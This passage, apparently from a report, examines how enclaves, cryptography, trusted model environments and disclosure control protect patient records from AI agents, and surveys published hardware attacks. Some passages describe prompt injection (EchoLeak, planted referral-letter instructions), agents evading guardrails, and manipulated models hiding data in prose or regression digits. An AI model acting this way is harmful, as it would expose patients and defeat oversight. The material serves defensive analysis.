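Enclave technologies differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, so users have to trust only a small amount of code. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, considers these better suited to running a full agent with little modification. However, the enclave then includes any flaws in the operating system. Intel is also moving toward protecting whole virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

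Customers who use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves trust Amazon's own hypervisor to measure the code and protect the keys. The enclaves can keep a hospital's own administrators away from the data. But a hospital worried about Amazon itself has to rely on Amazon's design, which aims to give Amazon's staff no access and which a third party has reviewed.

A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights and runs on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the main processor. Nvidia's H100 GPUs can extend the enclave's protection to the GPU. The enclave on the main processor encrypts the data again for the GPU, which decrypts it in private memory, turns off debugging and performance counters, and provides its own attestation. If a GPU lacks these features, the enclave can reserve it for its own use, but the data travels to it unencrypted.

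The same arrangement can protect the model from the hospital. The program in the enclave is a general loader that contains no secrets, and the model's owner releases the key to the weights after checking the same attestation document. The research group could then run a private model on the hospital's records without the group reading the records or the hospital reading the weights.

Enclaves are fairly cheap to run and much faster than purely cryptographic methods. In tests on Amazon's system, Jin and colleagues found that an agent took 25% to 38% longer to respond, plus about a tenth of a second to produce each attestation document. Forough and colleagues report that purely cryptographic methods slow computation by 100 to 10,000 times. The server in Jin and colleagues' tests cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because everything the program needed had to fit in memory. However,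 their agent called a language model that ran outside the enclave, so these figures do not include the time or money needed to protect the model. A hospital that used this set-up for patient records would have to send them to the model's provider.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation document proves that a program with a certain fingerprint started on a genuine processor with a certain firmware version. If the program adds a hash of its output to the document, the document also ties that output to the program. The document does not show that the program is safe or that its output is harmless.

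Jin and colleagues studied this gap in guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's inputs and responses and block those that break a rule. A developer who offers an agent online can falsely claim to use a guardrail. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer runs an open-source guardrail in an enclave and then loads the private agent into it. Users get proof that the guardrail checked a response, and the developer does not have to reveal how the agent works.

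The proof can be valid even when the guardrail makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of the non-factual examples. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and write an agent whose misleading answers get past it. The fingerprint does not cover the private agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

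The hospital faces the same problem. The hardware measures whatever it receives, so a noise generator with the rounding flaw that Mironov found would pass attestation. So would a program that reports the share of 34-year-old dentists in district 7 with the diagnosis, or a language model that someone had tampered with during training. The hospital still needs rules for which results may leave the enclave, and a later section covers them.

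Attestation may not establish which machine receives the data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection so that a user checks a genuine enclave but encrypts data for a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

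### Attacks on the memory

Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves that cloud companies use. Each attack in the table worked in a laboratory.

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Physical | $50 | Data protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
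| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software | None | AMD protected memory; forged attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel TDX protected memory; forged attestation |
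| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Not reported | AMD protected memory; forged attestation |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | None | A disk-encryption key and other data on AMD |

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and a memory module. They exploit a compromise that manufacturers made when they brought enclaves to servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory, instead of the 512 megabytes it had protected on PCs, so it switched to simpler encryption that always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text. An observer cannot read the text but can recognise repeats, and enough repeats can reveal a secret key.

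WireTap used this weakness to extract an attestation key in about 45 minutes, according to Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*. Battering RAM both observed and interfered with the memory, using a device that cost $50, according to Rankiteo's *Intel Corporation*. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also worked on DDR5, the type in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

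Stealing an attestation key does more damage than compromising a single server. Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines with every security update, and could then sign attestation documents for software running with no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. An attacker could therefore extract a key from one machine in a private workshop and use it to pose as an enclave elsewhere. The hospital would see a valid signature and release the decryption key for its records. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe locations.

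*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different omission. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so when the researchers made some updates to memory disappear, it carried on with old data. On Intel TDX, this let them read another customer's protected memory and make a virtual machine with a back door pass as a trusted one. A stronger TDX setting blocks the reading but not the forgery. The attacker needs only one visit to the server, to install the interposer, and De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, someone in the supply chain or a government could arrange that.

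### Which attacks the manufacturers will fix

Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from what they promise their enclaves will stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack does not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar reply. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 against another physical attack and describes them as an extra layer of defence.

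Customers often buy enclaves so that they do not have to trust the operator. Excluding physical attacks is a reasonable engineering limit if the servers are in a guarded building, but it leaves these customers relying on the operator, who employs the guards. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An enclave therefore protects the hospital much better from an administrator who logs in remotely than from one who can open the server.

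Manufacturers do fix flaws that attackers can exploit with software alone. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that makes AMD's security co-processor start up without its protections properly in place. The attacker can then read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD is issuing firmware fixes through server makers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system lowers the score because the attacker needs administrator privileges, even though an enclave is supposed to keep out the cloud company's own administrators.

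Seven months later, a team from the same university, ETH Zurich, announced Mior, which does much the same thing by exploiting a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on one current AMD processor. AMD listed firmware for Mior and processor updates for Skyfall dated August 2026. But it planned to send server makers the wider firmware updates only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, after which customers have to wait for the server makers.

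Intel's enclaves have had software flaws too. Intel (2026) released updates in August for high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages protected machines. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a review in which Google used manual checks, custom tools and AI models to find five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses in TDX. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities, but attackers can also use AI models to search for flaws.

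The hospital can reduce its risk by checking the firmware version in the attestation document and withholding its key from any machine that lacks the latest fixes. This does not help against flaws that are still secret, or against a machine that can forge the document.

### What an operator can see from outside

Even an enclave with no known flaw can leak information through side channels, which are observable effects of a computation other than its output. An operator who cannot read the records may still be able to measure how long the program runs, which parts of memory it uses and how much data it sends.

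A delay can reveal Dana's diagnosis to the operator, just as a deliberate pause in a query could reveal it to a requester. If the program goes straight to Dana's record, the operator also sees activity in one part of memory and may learn whose record the research group is interested in. When the result is text, encryption hides the words but not the length, so the operator can tell a short "no diagnosis found" from a page about treatment.

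In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to researchers who found that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a TDX machine by observing timing and the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Intel says software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, which leaves the job to whoever writes the program. This is manageable for a count. The program reads all 1,000 records in the same order every time, adds a one or a zero for each, and pads its answer to a fixed length.

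A language model is much harder to protect in this way because it writes one token at a time, and the length of its reply depends on what it has read. Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation among the open problems. They also cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that could let one customer reconstruct another's whole conversation from data left in a shared GPU's memory.

### When an agent works inside the enclave

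The comparison program reads one table and sends out one result. An agent in the same enclave may search the web, call other companies' software, save notes for later and hand tasks to other agents. Each of these actions can send data out of the enclave, where the hardware no longer protects it.

An honest agent can leak data by doing its job. If it notices that Dana stayed unusually long, it might search the web for reactions between the drug and chemicals that dentists handle. The search company then learns that a dentist who takes the drug may be ill. A more thorough agent might add her age and district to get better results. This leak can happen even though nobody has broken into the enclave and its attestation document is still valid.

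Attackers can provoke such leaks through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the agent will read. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An enclave would not have stopped this, because the software was acting on its model's output. In the hospital's case, the instructions could be in a referral letter attached to a patient's record.

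An enclave can encrypt an agent's notes before storing them on the cloud company's disks. The company then cannot read the notes, but it can still replace them with an older copy. If the notes include the hospital's log of queries or the remaining privacy budget, restoring yesterday's copy gives the requester back whatever budget it has used since. Forough and colleagues note that enclaves need an additional mechanism to prevent such rollbacks. The hospital could keep the budget on its own server and have the enclave check it before every answer.

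When several agents work together, each can run in its own enclave and check the others' attestation documents. These documents show which software each agent runs, but not whether the task's meaning changed as it passed between agents. For example, the research group might ask for average stays, and the third agent in the chain might receive a request for a list of the longest ones. Forough and colleagues compared seven systems that use enclaves to protect language models or agents. Two fully protected the agent's tool calls from tampering, and one fully protected its memory. None fully prevented the replay of old messages or leaks through side channels.

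The hospital can avoid much of this by giving the agent no network connection and letting it send out only one result, after a check. The agent could not then look up drug reactions unless the hospital had already copied a reference database into the enclave.

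## Who can do the computing if the requester cannot?

An enclave protects the hospital's records from the cloud company only as long as the chip maker's design remains secure. Cryptography avoids the need to trust the chip maker because it lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is too slow to run the kind of language model the research group wants to use. Other designs keep the enclave and restrict what leaves it. A language model can act as a go-between that gives only a few permitted answers, or a service can add noise to every total it releases.

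### Two millionaires

In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. They could each tell their wealth to a friend they both trust. Secure multi-party computation replaces the friend with a protocol in which the parties exchange encrypted messages and learn the result of an agreed calculation, but nothing else about each other's inputs.

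*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual technique for two parties, called a garbled circuit. Suppose Ann and Ben each reduce their fortune to one bit, 1 if they have more than $10 million and 0 otherwise. They want to know whether Ann is in a higher bracket than Ben, which is true only if her bit is 1 and his is 0.

1. Ann makes up four random keys, one for each value her bit could have and one for each value Ben's could have.
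2. For each of the four combinations, she encrypts the right answer with the two matching keys. She then shuffles the four encrypted answers.
3. She sends Ben the encrypted answers and the key for her own bit. The key is a random number, so it does not show Ben whether her bit is 0 or 1.
4. Ben gets the key for his bit through a protocol called oblivious transfer. He receives one of Ann's two keys without learning the other, and Ann does not learn which one he took.
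5. Ben's two keys open exactly one of the four answers, and he tells Ann what it is.

Software compares exact fortunes by linking many such steps, each of which produces a key for the next. The amount of work grows with the number of steps.

The protocol does not limit what the answer reveals. If Ann's fortune is a 32-bit number, one comparison reveals little about it. But if Ben can repeat the comparison, claiming a different fortune each time, he can halve the remaining range with every answer and find Ann's exact fortune in 32 runs.

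Homomorphic encryption suits cases where one party does all the computing. Ann encrypts her bit, a, and sends it to Ben, who cannot decrypt it. Using his own bit, b, he calculates a × (1 − b) on the encrypted value and returns the encrypted result. Ann decrypts it and gets 1 if she is in the higher bracket.

In the same way, the hospital could encrypt its patients' notes and have the research group run its own model on them. Only the hospital could decrypt the results, so it could decide which ones to release. But encryption alone does not prove that the group ran the right model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs the language model Llama-3-8B on encrypted text. They assume that the server may try to learn the data but will follow the protocol. Multi-party methods often rely on the parties not colluding. In the Boston wage survey, for example, the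 two organisations that held the shares could have combined them to read every employer's figures.

### What cryptography costs

These methods handle counts and averages well, and the drug study needs nothing else. They can also run a small, fixed prediction model. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) splits such a model's work between two servers. In large batches, each prediction takes about 10 milliseconds and 1 MB of traffic, not counting preparation.

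Language models are much harder to run on encrypted data. The kind of homomorphic encryption usually used for this can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so programmers have to replace the model's other functions with approximations. Each multiplication also reduces how many more multiplications can be done on the encrypted result. A slow step called bootstrapping raises that limit again, and a language model needs it many times.

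*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest results. The homomorphic figures for generating text come from *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), which describes a system that keeps the whole process encrypted. For multi-party computation, *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, cites a system called PUMA.

| Task | Method | Time |
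|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic, one H100 GPU | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic, eight H100 GPUs | 25.3 seconds |
| A 7-billion-parameter model writes one token | Multi-party, three parties | About 5 minutes |
| GPT-2 small writes one token | Homomorphic, H100 GPU | 9 minutes |
| Llama-3-8B writes one token (projected) | Homomorphic | 26 minutes for bootstrapping alone |

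The hospital could therefore have a small model read 1,000 short notes in about 26 hours on one GPU, or seven hours on eight. This is expensive but possible if the hospital needs only a one-word label for each note. At the projected speed, a 300-token reply would take more than five days, and an agent may write thousands of tokens before it settles on a single query. Llama-3-8B is also far less capable than the models companies now use as agents.

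Run times are falling fast. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds for the 128-token task on one H100, and You and colleagues published their 94.5-second result two months later, using a different method. But enclaves are still much faster. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which an enclave slows a language model by less than 7%.

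### Encrypting what agents send

*AgentCrypt*, by researchers at J.P. Morgan, avoids most of this overhead by encrypting what an agent sends instead of everything it computes. Language models make mistakes, so the protection does not depend on the model. Each database cell has a tag listing who may read it. A separate program, called a wrapper, encrypts whatever the data holder's agent sends out, so only people with the right permission can decrypt it.

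In one example, an HR agent asks an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, but confuses him with Aaron. Aron's manager receives Aaron's salary but cannot read it, because the wrapper encrypted it for Aaron's manager.

If an answer depends on several cells, only someone who may read all of them can decrypt it. This prevents people from using conditions to learn about cells they may not read. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may read either salary, but she could learn something about Charlie's from which one she gets. She therefore cannot decrypt the answer, because it also depends on Charlie's salary.

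The same rule would stop the drug study, because the research group may not read any patient's record. *AgentCrypt* allows exceptions for approved tools, such as one that calculates averages, but the group could then use differencing to work out individual values. The paper suggests adding differential privacy to limit this. The data holder's agent normally reads the records unencrypted, but homomorphic encryption is an option when the agent must not see their contents.

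In tests, privacy held in all 914 scenarios and the agents gave the right result in 84%. The 84% is inflated because the total counts the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. In the other 338 scenarios, which the paper classes as attacks, the agents were right about 63% of the time. The perfect privacy score follows from the design, since nobody without the key can read an answer, however badly the agent behaves. But this protects only data that someone has tagged correctly. The system stops with an error if a tag is missing, but if a tag names the wrong readers, they would be able to read the data.

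### A language model as the trusted friend

Shumailov and colleagues propose going back to Yao's trusted friend and giving the job to a language model. They call the arrangement a trusted capable model environment. The two millionaires would agree on four things:

- the model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- the prompt, which asks it to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
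- the permitted inputs, which are two 32-bit whole numbers
- the permitted outputs, which are the words "first" and "second"

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to compare two numbers is wasteful. But a model can also handle questions that nobody knows how to write as a precise calculation. For example, two research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could check whether a company stores its customers' data carelessly, without seeing the company's code.

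The environment has to meet three requirements. First, the model must keep nothing from one run to the next, so that one party's data cannot turn up in a later answer. Second, the paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed in advance, and everyone must be able to verify those paths, the model and the prompt. Third, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip that the users X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip loses its memory when the power goes off, can answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and sits in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

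No such chip exists, and they say current technology only partly meets each of the three requirements. An enclave can provide much of the isolation. But full verification then requires open code and an open model, and an attacker who can download the model can try inputs on their own copy until one makes it misbehave.

The guarantee is also weaker than in cryptography. Garbled circuits come with a proof that the answer is correct and that the protocol reveals nothing else about the inputs. A prompt in ordinary language may not define a single correct answer. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether graphs were correctly coloured with three colours, it was right only 35% of the time. It wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a precise task is still better left to a program.

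### Building and testing one

Duddu and He built a working version, which they call a trusted model environment. It runs open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave that covers an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. They tested it on answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several parties' private sets share, and searching a private database.

An enclave alone did not keep the secrets, because a requester could prompt the model to repeat them. Duddu and He therefore added two defences. The first trains the model not to leak secrets even when an automated attacker alters its internal activity to cause a leak. The second is a separate model, Qwen3-8B, that checks each answer and, if it finds a leak, rewrites the answer without the protected details.

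The table shows how often hostile questions about a document made the system reveal a protected item, word for word or in a paraphrase.

| Model | Enclave only | With training | With training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

Across all three uses, the full system leaked in at most 5% of cases. The models' scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests fell by up to 5.3 percentage points. Their answers to the tasks were usually almost as good as before, but Gemma's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

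Checking an answer takes longer than producing it. A model needed 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added 29.4 more. Searching a database is even slower. To hide from the operator which records are relevant, the model reads every record in the same order for every question and takes notes. This cut an observer's success at identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. At 2 to 3 seconds per record, one search of the hospital's 1,000 patients would take between half an hour and an hour, although one pass can serve several requesters.

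Duddu and He acknowledge that their leak rates are a lower bound on the true leakage, so the rates are less reassuring for the hospital than they look. They used software to decide what counted as protected, and it marked names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. It did not mark diagnoses, so the tests would not have counted an answer that gave away Dana's diagnosis. They also left out questions whose correct answer was itself a protected item. The judge used to detect paraphrased leaks was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

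The tests also scored each answer separately, so they would not have caught a differencing attack.

### What a limit on answers buys

Restricting the model to a few permitted answers gives a firmer limit than asking another model to look for leaks. An answer chosen from k options can carry at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a whole number from 1 to 10 at most 3.3. If the model can also refuse to answer, a yes/no question has three possible responses, and the limit rises to 1.6 bits.

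A free-text reply can carry far more information. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a reply of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,661 bits. The diagnoses of all 1,000 patients need at most 1,000 bits, so a manipulated model could hide the whole column in one paragraph that looks like ordinary prose. Limiting the reply to yes or no prevents this, however the requester manipulates the model.

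But the limit applies to each answer separately, and a requester can ask many questions. One yes/no question per patient gives every diagnosis in 1,000 questions. The requester could also avoid naming anyone by picking about half the patients at random, asking whether the number of diagnoses among them is odd, and repeating this with other random groups. Each question covers about 500 people and looks like a request for a statistic. After about 1,010 of them, the requester can almost always work out every diagnosis. This would take around three hours if Duddu and He's checker ran on every answer and the environment handled questions one at a time.

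A requester cannot do it with many fewer questions. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower bound on the number of questions needed to identify one of K equally likely possibilities:

number of questions ≥ ((1 − p) × log₂ K − 1) / I

Here p is the chance of error the attacker accepts, and I is the number of bits each answer reveals. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible columns of diagnoses, so with yes/no answers and a 5% chance of error, the attacker needs at least 949 questions. Kaneko and Baldwin derive this version for answers that are statistically independent once the secret is fixed. If answers are limited to yes or no, it also covers an agent that adapts each question to the earlier answers, because no answer can reveal more than one bit. If the agent already knows that exactly 213 patients have the diagnosis, fewer columns are possible, and the minimum falls to about 700.

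Their main theorem for adaptive attackers gives a simpler formula, log₂(1/p)/I, but it cannot hold for exact answers. It implies that an attacker would need at least seven yes/no questions to learn one patient's diagnosis with a 1% chance of error, when one truthful answer to "Does Dana have it?" is enough.

That example also shows the weakness of limiting the number of answers. If the hospital allows only 20 yes/no questions, nobody can copy the table, but the requester can still use one question to ask about Dana. Differential privacy would instead limit what the answers reveal about each patient.

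In Shumailov and colleagues' design, Dana is protected because every party must approve the prompt, and the hospital would reject a question about one person. This works for a regulator who asks one question a year. But if an agent writes a new question every few seconds, the hospital would have to approve each one or delegate approval to another program, which would then have all the difficulties of query auditing.

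### A record's path through Google's system

Google runs a service that lets a model read private text but releases only noisy totals. Google calls the method confidential federated analytics and the results "provably private insights". *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. For example, Google uses the service in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech, to learn what people record, such as meetings or notes to themselves, without reading the transcripts.

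Suppose Dana has agreed to help improve the app and dictates a note about her diagnosis. Before uploading the transcript, her phone encrypts it with a key from a key service that runs in an enclave. The phone first checks that the service's software appears in a public log that is hard to alter secretly. It also attaches an access policy, which must be in the log too. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy settings they must use, and how many times they may process it.

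Google's servers store and transmit the encrypted transcript, but they cannot decrypt it. When a program requests the decryption key, the key service checks that the program is running in an enclave and that the policy allows it. The service also records how much of the privacy budget remains. If Google restarted the service to wipe this record, it would also destroy the decryption keys. This prevents the rollbacks described in the previous section.

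Inside an approved enclave, a small Gemma model reads Dana's transcript and assigns it to a topic. The software then resets the model before it reads anyone else's. Another program counts the topics across many transcripts, limits how much each upload can contribute, and adds noise to the totals. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

The access policy does not restrict the model's prompt, so the analysts can change it at any time. They could even ask whether a transcript mentions a 34-year-old dentist from district 7, because Dana's upload would change the total by only a limited amount, which the noise would hide. The hospital could use the same arrangement to let agents write their own questions, as long as it kept to a fixed budget.

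Cheu and colleagues give an example of how the limit on contributions can itself leak information. Suppose the system sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. An attacker adds 99 fake uploads to Alice's, 82 that cover one topic and 17 that cover two. Hers is then 83rd in order whether it covers one topic or two, so the limit equals the number of topics she covered. To prevent this, the system chooses its limits by running a differentially private method on a random sample of uploads, which it leaves out of the final totals.

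### What the proof leaves out

Google has published the code, the model and the policies, so anyone can compile the programs and compare them with the log. But the proof that Google's servers run those programs comes from the enclave. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, say their claims are subject to "known weaknesses" in current enclaves. Recorder's data is processed on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the technologies that researchers have since broken in several ways, and Google owns the building that houses the servers.

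Cheu and colleagues also say the system does not yet protect against side channels. Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time, because the key service relies on a clock that Google controls. If the clock were far off, phones would stop uploading, so Google has a reason to keep it roughly right.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. Lagzdin and Ramage give a user-level ε of 1 for a published chart of Recorder topics. But Cheu and colleagues say the system protects each upload separately, so the two statements agree only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. If Dana's phone uploaded ten transcripts, each with an ε of 1, her total ε could be as high as 10. Google plans to let the system group uploads by user and by period.

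The totals are also easy to protect because they are counts in categories. The research systems Clio and Urania release written summaries of what people said, which raises problems that a later section covers.

In May 2026, Google announced a version that relies less on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova (*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, 2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels in enclaves, so they add a layer of cryptography. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages together without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold information that can decrypt the total, with noise added, but cannot decrypt any single message. Someone who broke into the enclave would find no readable individual data.

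The new method's first announced use is in SafetyCore, the Android service behind warnings about unwanted content, where Google wants to measure how well its detectors work. The method can add up encrypted numbers, but it does not let a model on Google's servers read an encrypted transcript. So any reading has to happen on the phone, where only smaller models fit.

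## Who decides which results may leave?

Google's system can release its results automatically because they are all noisy counts. Researchers often want regression results, survival curves, charts or a trained model, and no single formula makes all of these safe. Most services that hold sensitive records for research therefore have researchers work inside a protected environment and have staff check each result before it leaves.

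The check belongs to a set of precautions called the Five Safes, which began at the UK's Office for National Statistics. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) lists them:

- Safe data: the service removes or replaces names and gives researchers no more data than they need.
- Safe projects: someone has approved the project as an appropriate use of the data.
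- Safe people: the researchers have training and authorisation.
- Safe settings: data can enter and leave the environment only through approved channels.
- Safe outputs: someone has screened the results to make sure they do not disclose anyone's information.

Each precaution makes up for weaknesses in the others. Dana's record is recognisable without her name, so the service relies on the setting to stop people from copying it and on the researchers not to look for her. The third precaution is weaker when the researcher is an AI agent, because an agent cannot sign a contract or lose its job for breaking one, so only the people who run it can be held responsible.

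A service can also claim to follow the framework without applying all of it. *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on British health data bodies by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, alleges that UK Biobank, which holds health data on British volunteers, claimed to follow the Five Safes while its platform let researchers download whatever they liked.

### The rules for a table

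Checkers use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for keeping published statistics from revealing individuals. The most common rule sets a minimum count. Suppose the hospital hides any count below ten, and the research group wants to release this table of patients with the diagnosis:

| District | Take the drug | Do not take it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | hidden | 16 | 22 |
| 8 | 14 | 17 | 31 |
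| 9 | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Total | 32 | 58 | 90 |

Anyone can work out the missing count by subtracting 16 from 22, which gives six. To prevent this, the hospital also has to hide another count in the same row, another in the same column, and a fourth that would reveal those two. If it hides all four counts for districts 7 and 8, the totals show only that the missing count is between 0 and 20. This withholds three harmless counts to protect one, and it fails if another group's table has already shown the 14 for district 8. A checker therefore needs a record of what the hospital has already released, as a query auditor does.

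The hospital also needs to hide zeros. If it hid counts from one to nine but printed zeros, a hidden count of 34-year-old dentists in district 7 with the diagnosis could not be zero, so it would show that Dana has it. A large count can be just as revealing. If 15 patients from one workplace are counted and all 15 have the diagnosis, the table reveals the diagnosis of each of them.

Totals of money or time need a dominance rule, because one person can account for most of a total. Suppose 12 patients from one district stayed a total of 200 nights. One stayed 150, another stayed 40, and the other ten stayed one each. The patient who stayed 40 nights can subtract their own stay from the total and learn that nobody else stayed more than 160, which is close to the actual longest stay of 150. A common version of the rule blocks a total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest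 contribution to within, say, 10%.

Checkers also look for statistics that reveal a single person's record. The longest stay in a table is one patient's stay. A residual, which is the true value minus the model's prediction, reveals the true value to anyone who can calculate the prediction. If the model predicts 6.5 nights for Dana and her residual is −2.5, she stayed four. Regression coefficients usually need less scrutiny because each one depends on many patients.

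No theory dictates a minimum count of ten. Felix Ritchie, an economist who studies disclosure control, has argued that services choose their thresholds mainly to match one another. Differential privacy adds noise to every count instead of using a threshold. Most British research environments treat their rules as rules of thumb, so a researcher may ask for an exception if a result is important and reveals nothing confidential. That flexibility suits people who rarely ask, but an agent could write a plausible case for an exception with every table it submits.

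Software can enforce the simplest rules. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) tests a system that queries several hospitals' records and, at each site, rounds the counts and suppresses small groups. Each query returned the same count on all three runs, so a requester could not remove the effect of the rounding by repeating a query and averaging the results.

Rounding still leaks information, though. Suppose the hospital rounds to the nearest ten, and a requester asks for the number of diagnoses in a large group without Dana, then in the same group with Dana added. If she has the diagnosis, the true count goes up by one, and about one time in ten this pushes the rounded count to the next ten. If she does not have it, the rounded count never changes. Repeating this with thirty different groups would reveal a diagnosis about 96% of the time. Few people would bother to send those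 60 queries, but an agent could send them in minutes.

### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY, which a team at the University of Oxford runs for NHS England, lets approved researchers analyse the records of tens of millions of GP patients without opening any of them. Using the dummy-data method described earlier, researchers write and debug their code on made-up records, and the system runs it on the real ones.

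Files about individual patients stay where the researcher cannot open them. Summary tables and charts go to a restricted area, where the researcher can view them. The researcher then asks to release particular files, which trained staff check.

OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of the code that researchers run. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) describes an earlier service of this kind, which Cornell University hosted until October 2022.

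The design suits an AI agent because agents are good at writing and debugging code, and neither task requires real patient records. The agent can make many mistakes on the dummy data without compromising patient privacy. It can also run on a company's servers outside the hospital, since it handles only column names, dummy data and released results.

If an agent's model runs outside the environment, showing it a table of its results is already a release. A human researcher can look at the table inside the environment, notice that half the ages are missing, and fix the code before asking for anything to leave. The hospital can make the agent wait for a checker after every attempt, or have a person inside describe the problem, though that description is also an output.

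It could also run the model inside. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) did this with data from All of Us, a large American health study that restricts the export of participants' records. It used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model small enough to run on the computers in the study's secure workbench, but far weaker than the best hosted models. UK LLC does not allow even a model like this to run inside.

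Disclosure rules also assume that the code isn't designed to leak data. Ordinary software stores a number to about 15 significant digits. A malicious program could keep the first three digits of a regression coefficient and use the other 12 to hide about 40 bits of data. A table of 26 such coefficients could carry a yes-or-no diagnosis for all 1,000 patients and still look normal to a checker. Rounding every coefficient to three digits removes the hidden data. Publishing the code also deters this trick, but only if somebody reads it, which is harder when agents write a lot of code.

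### A platform that does the reading and writing

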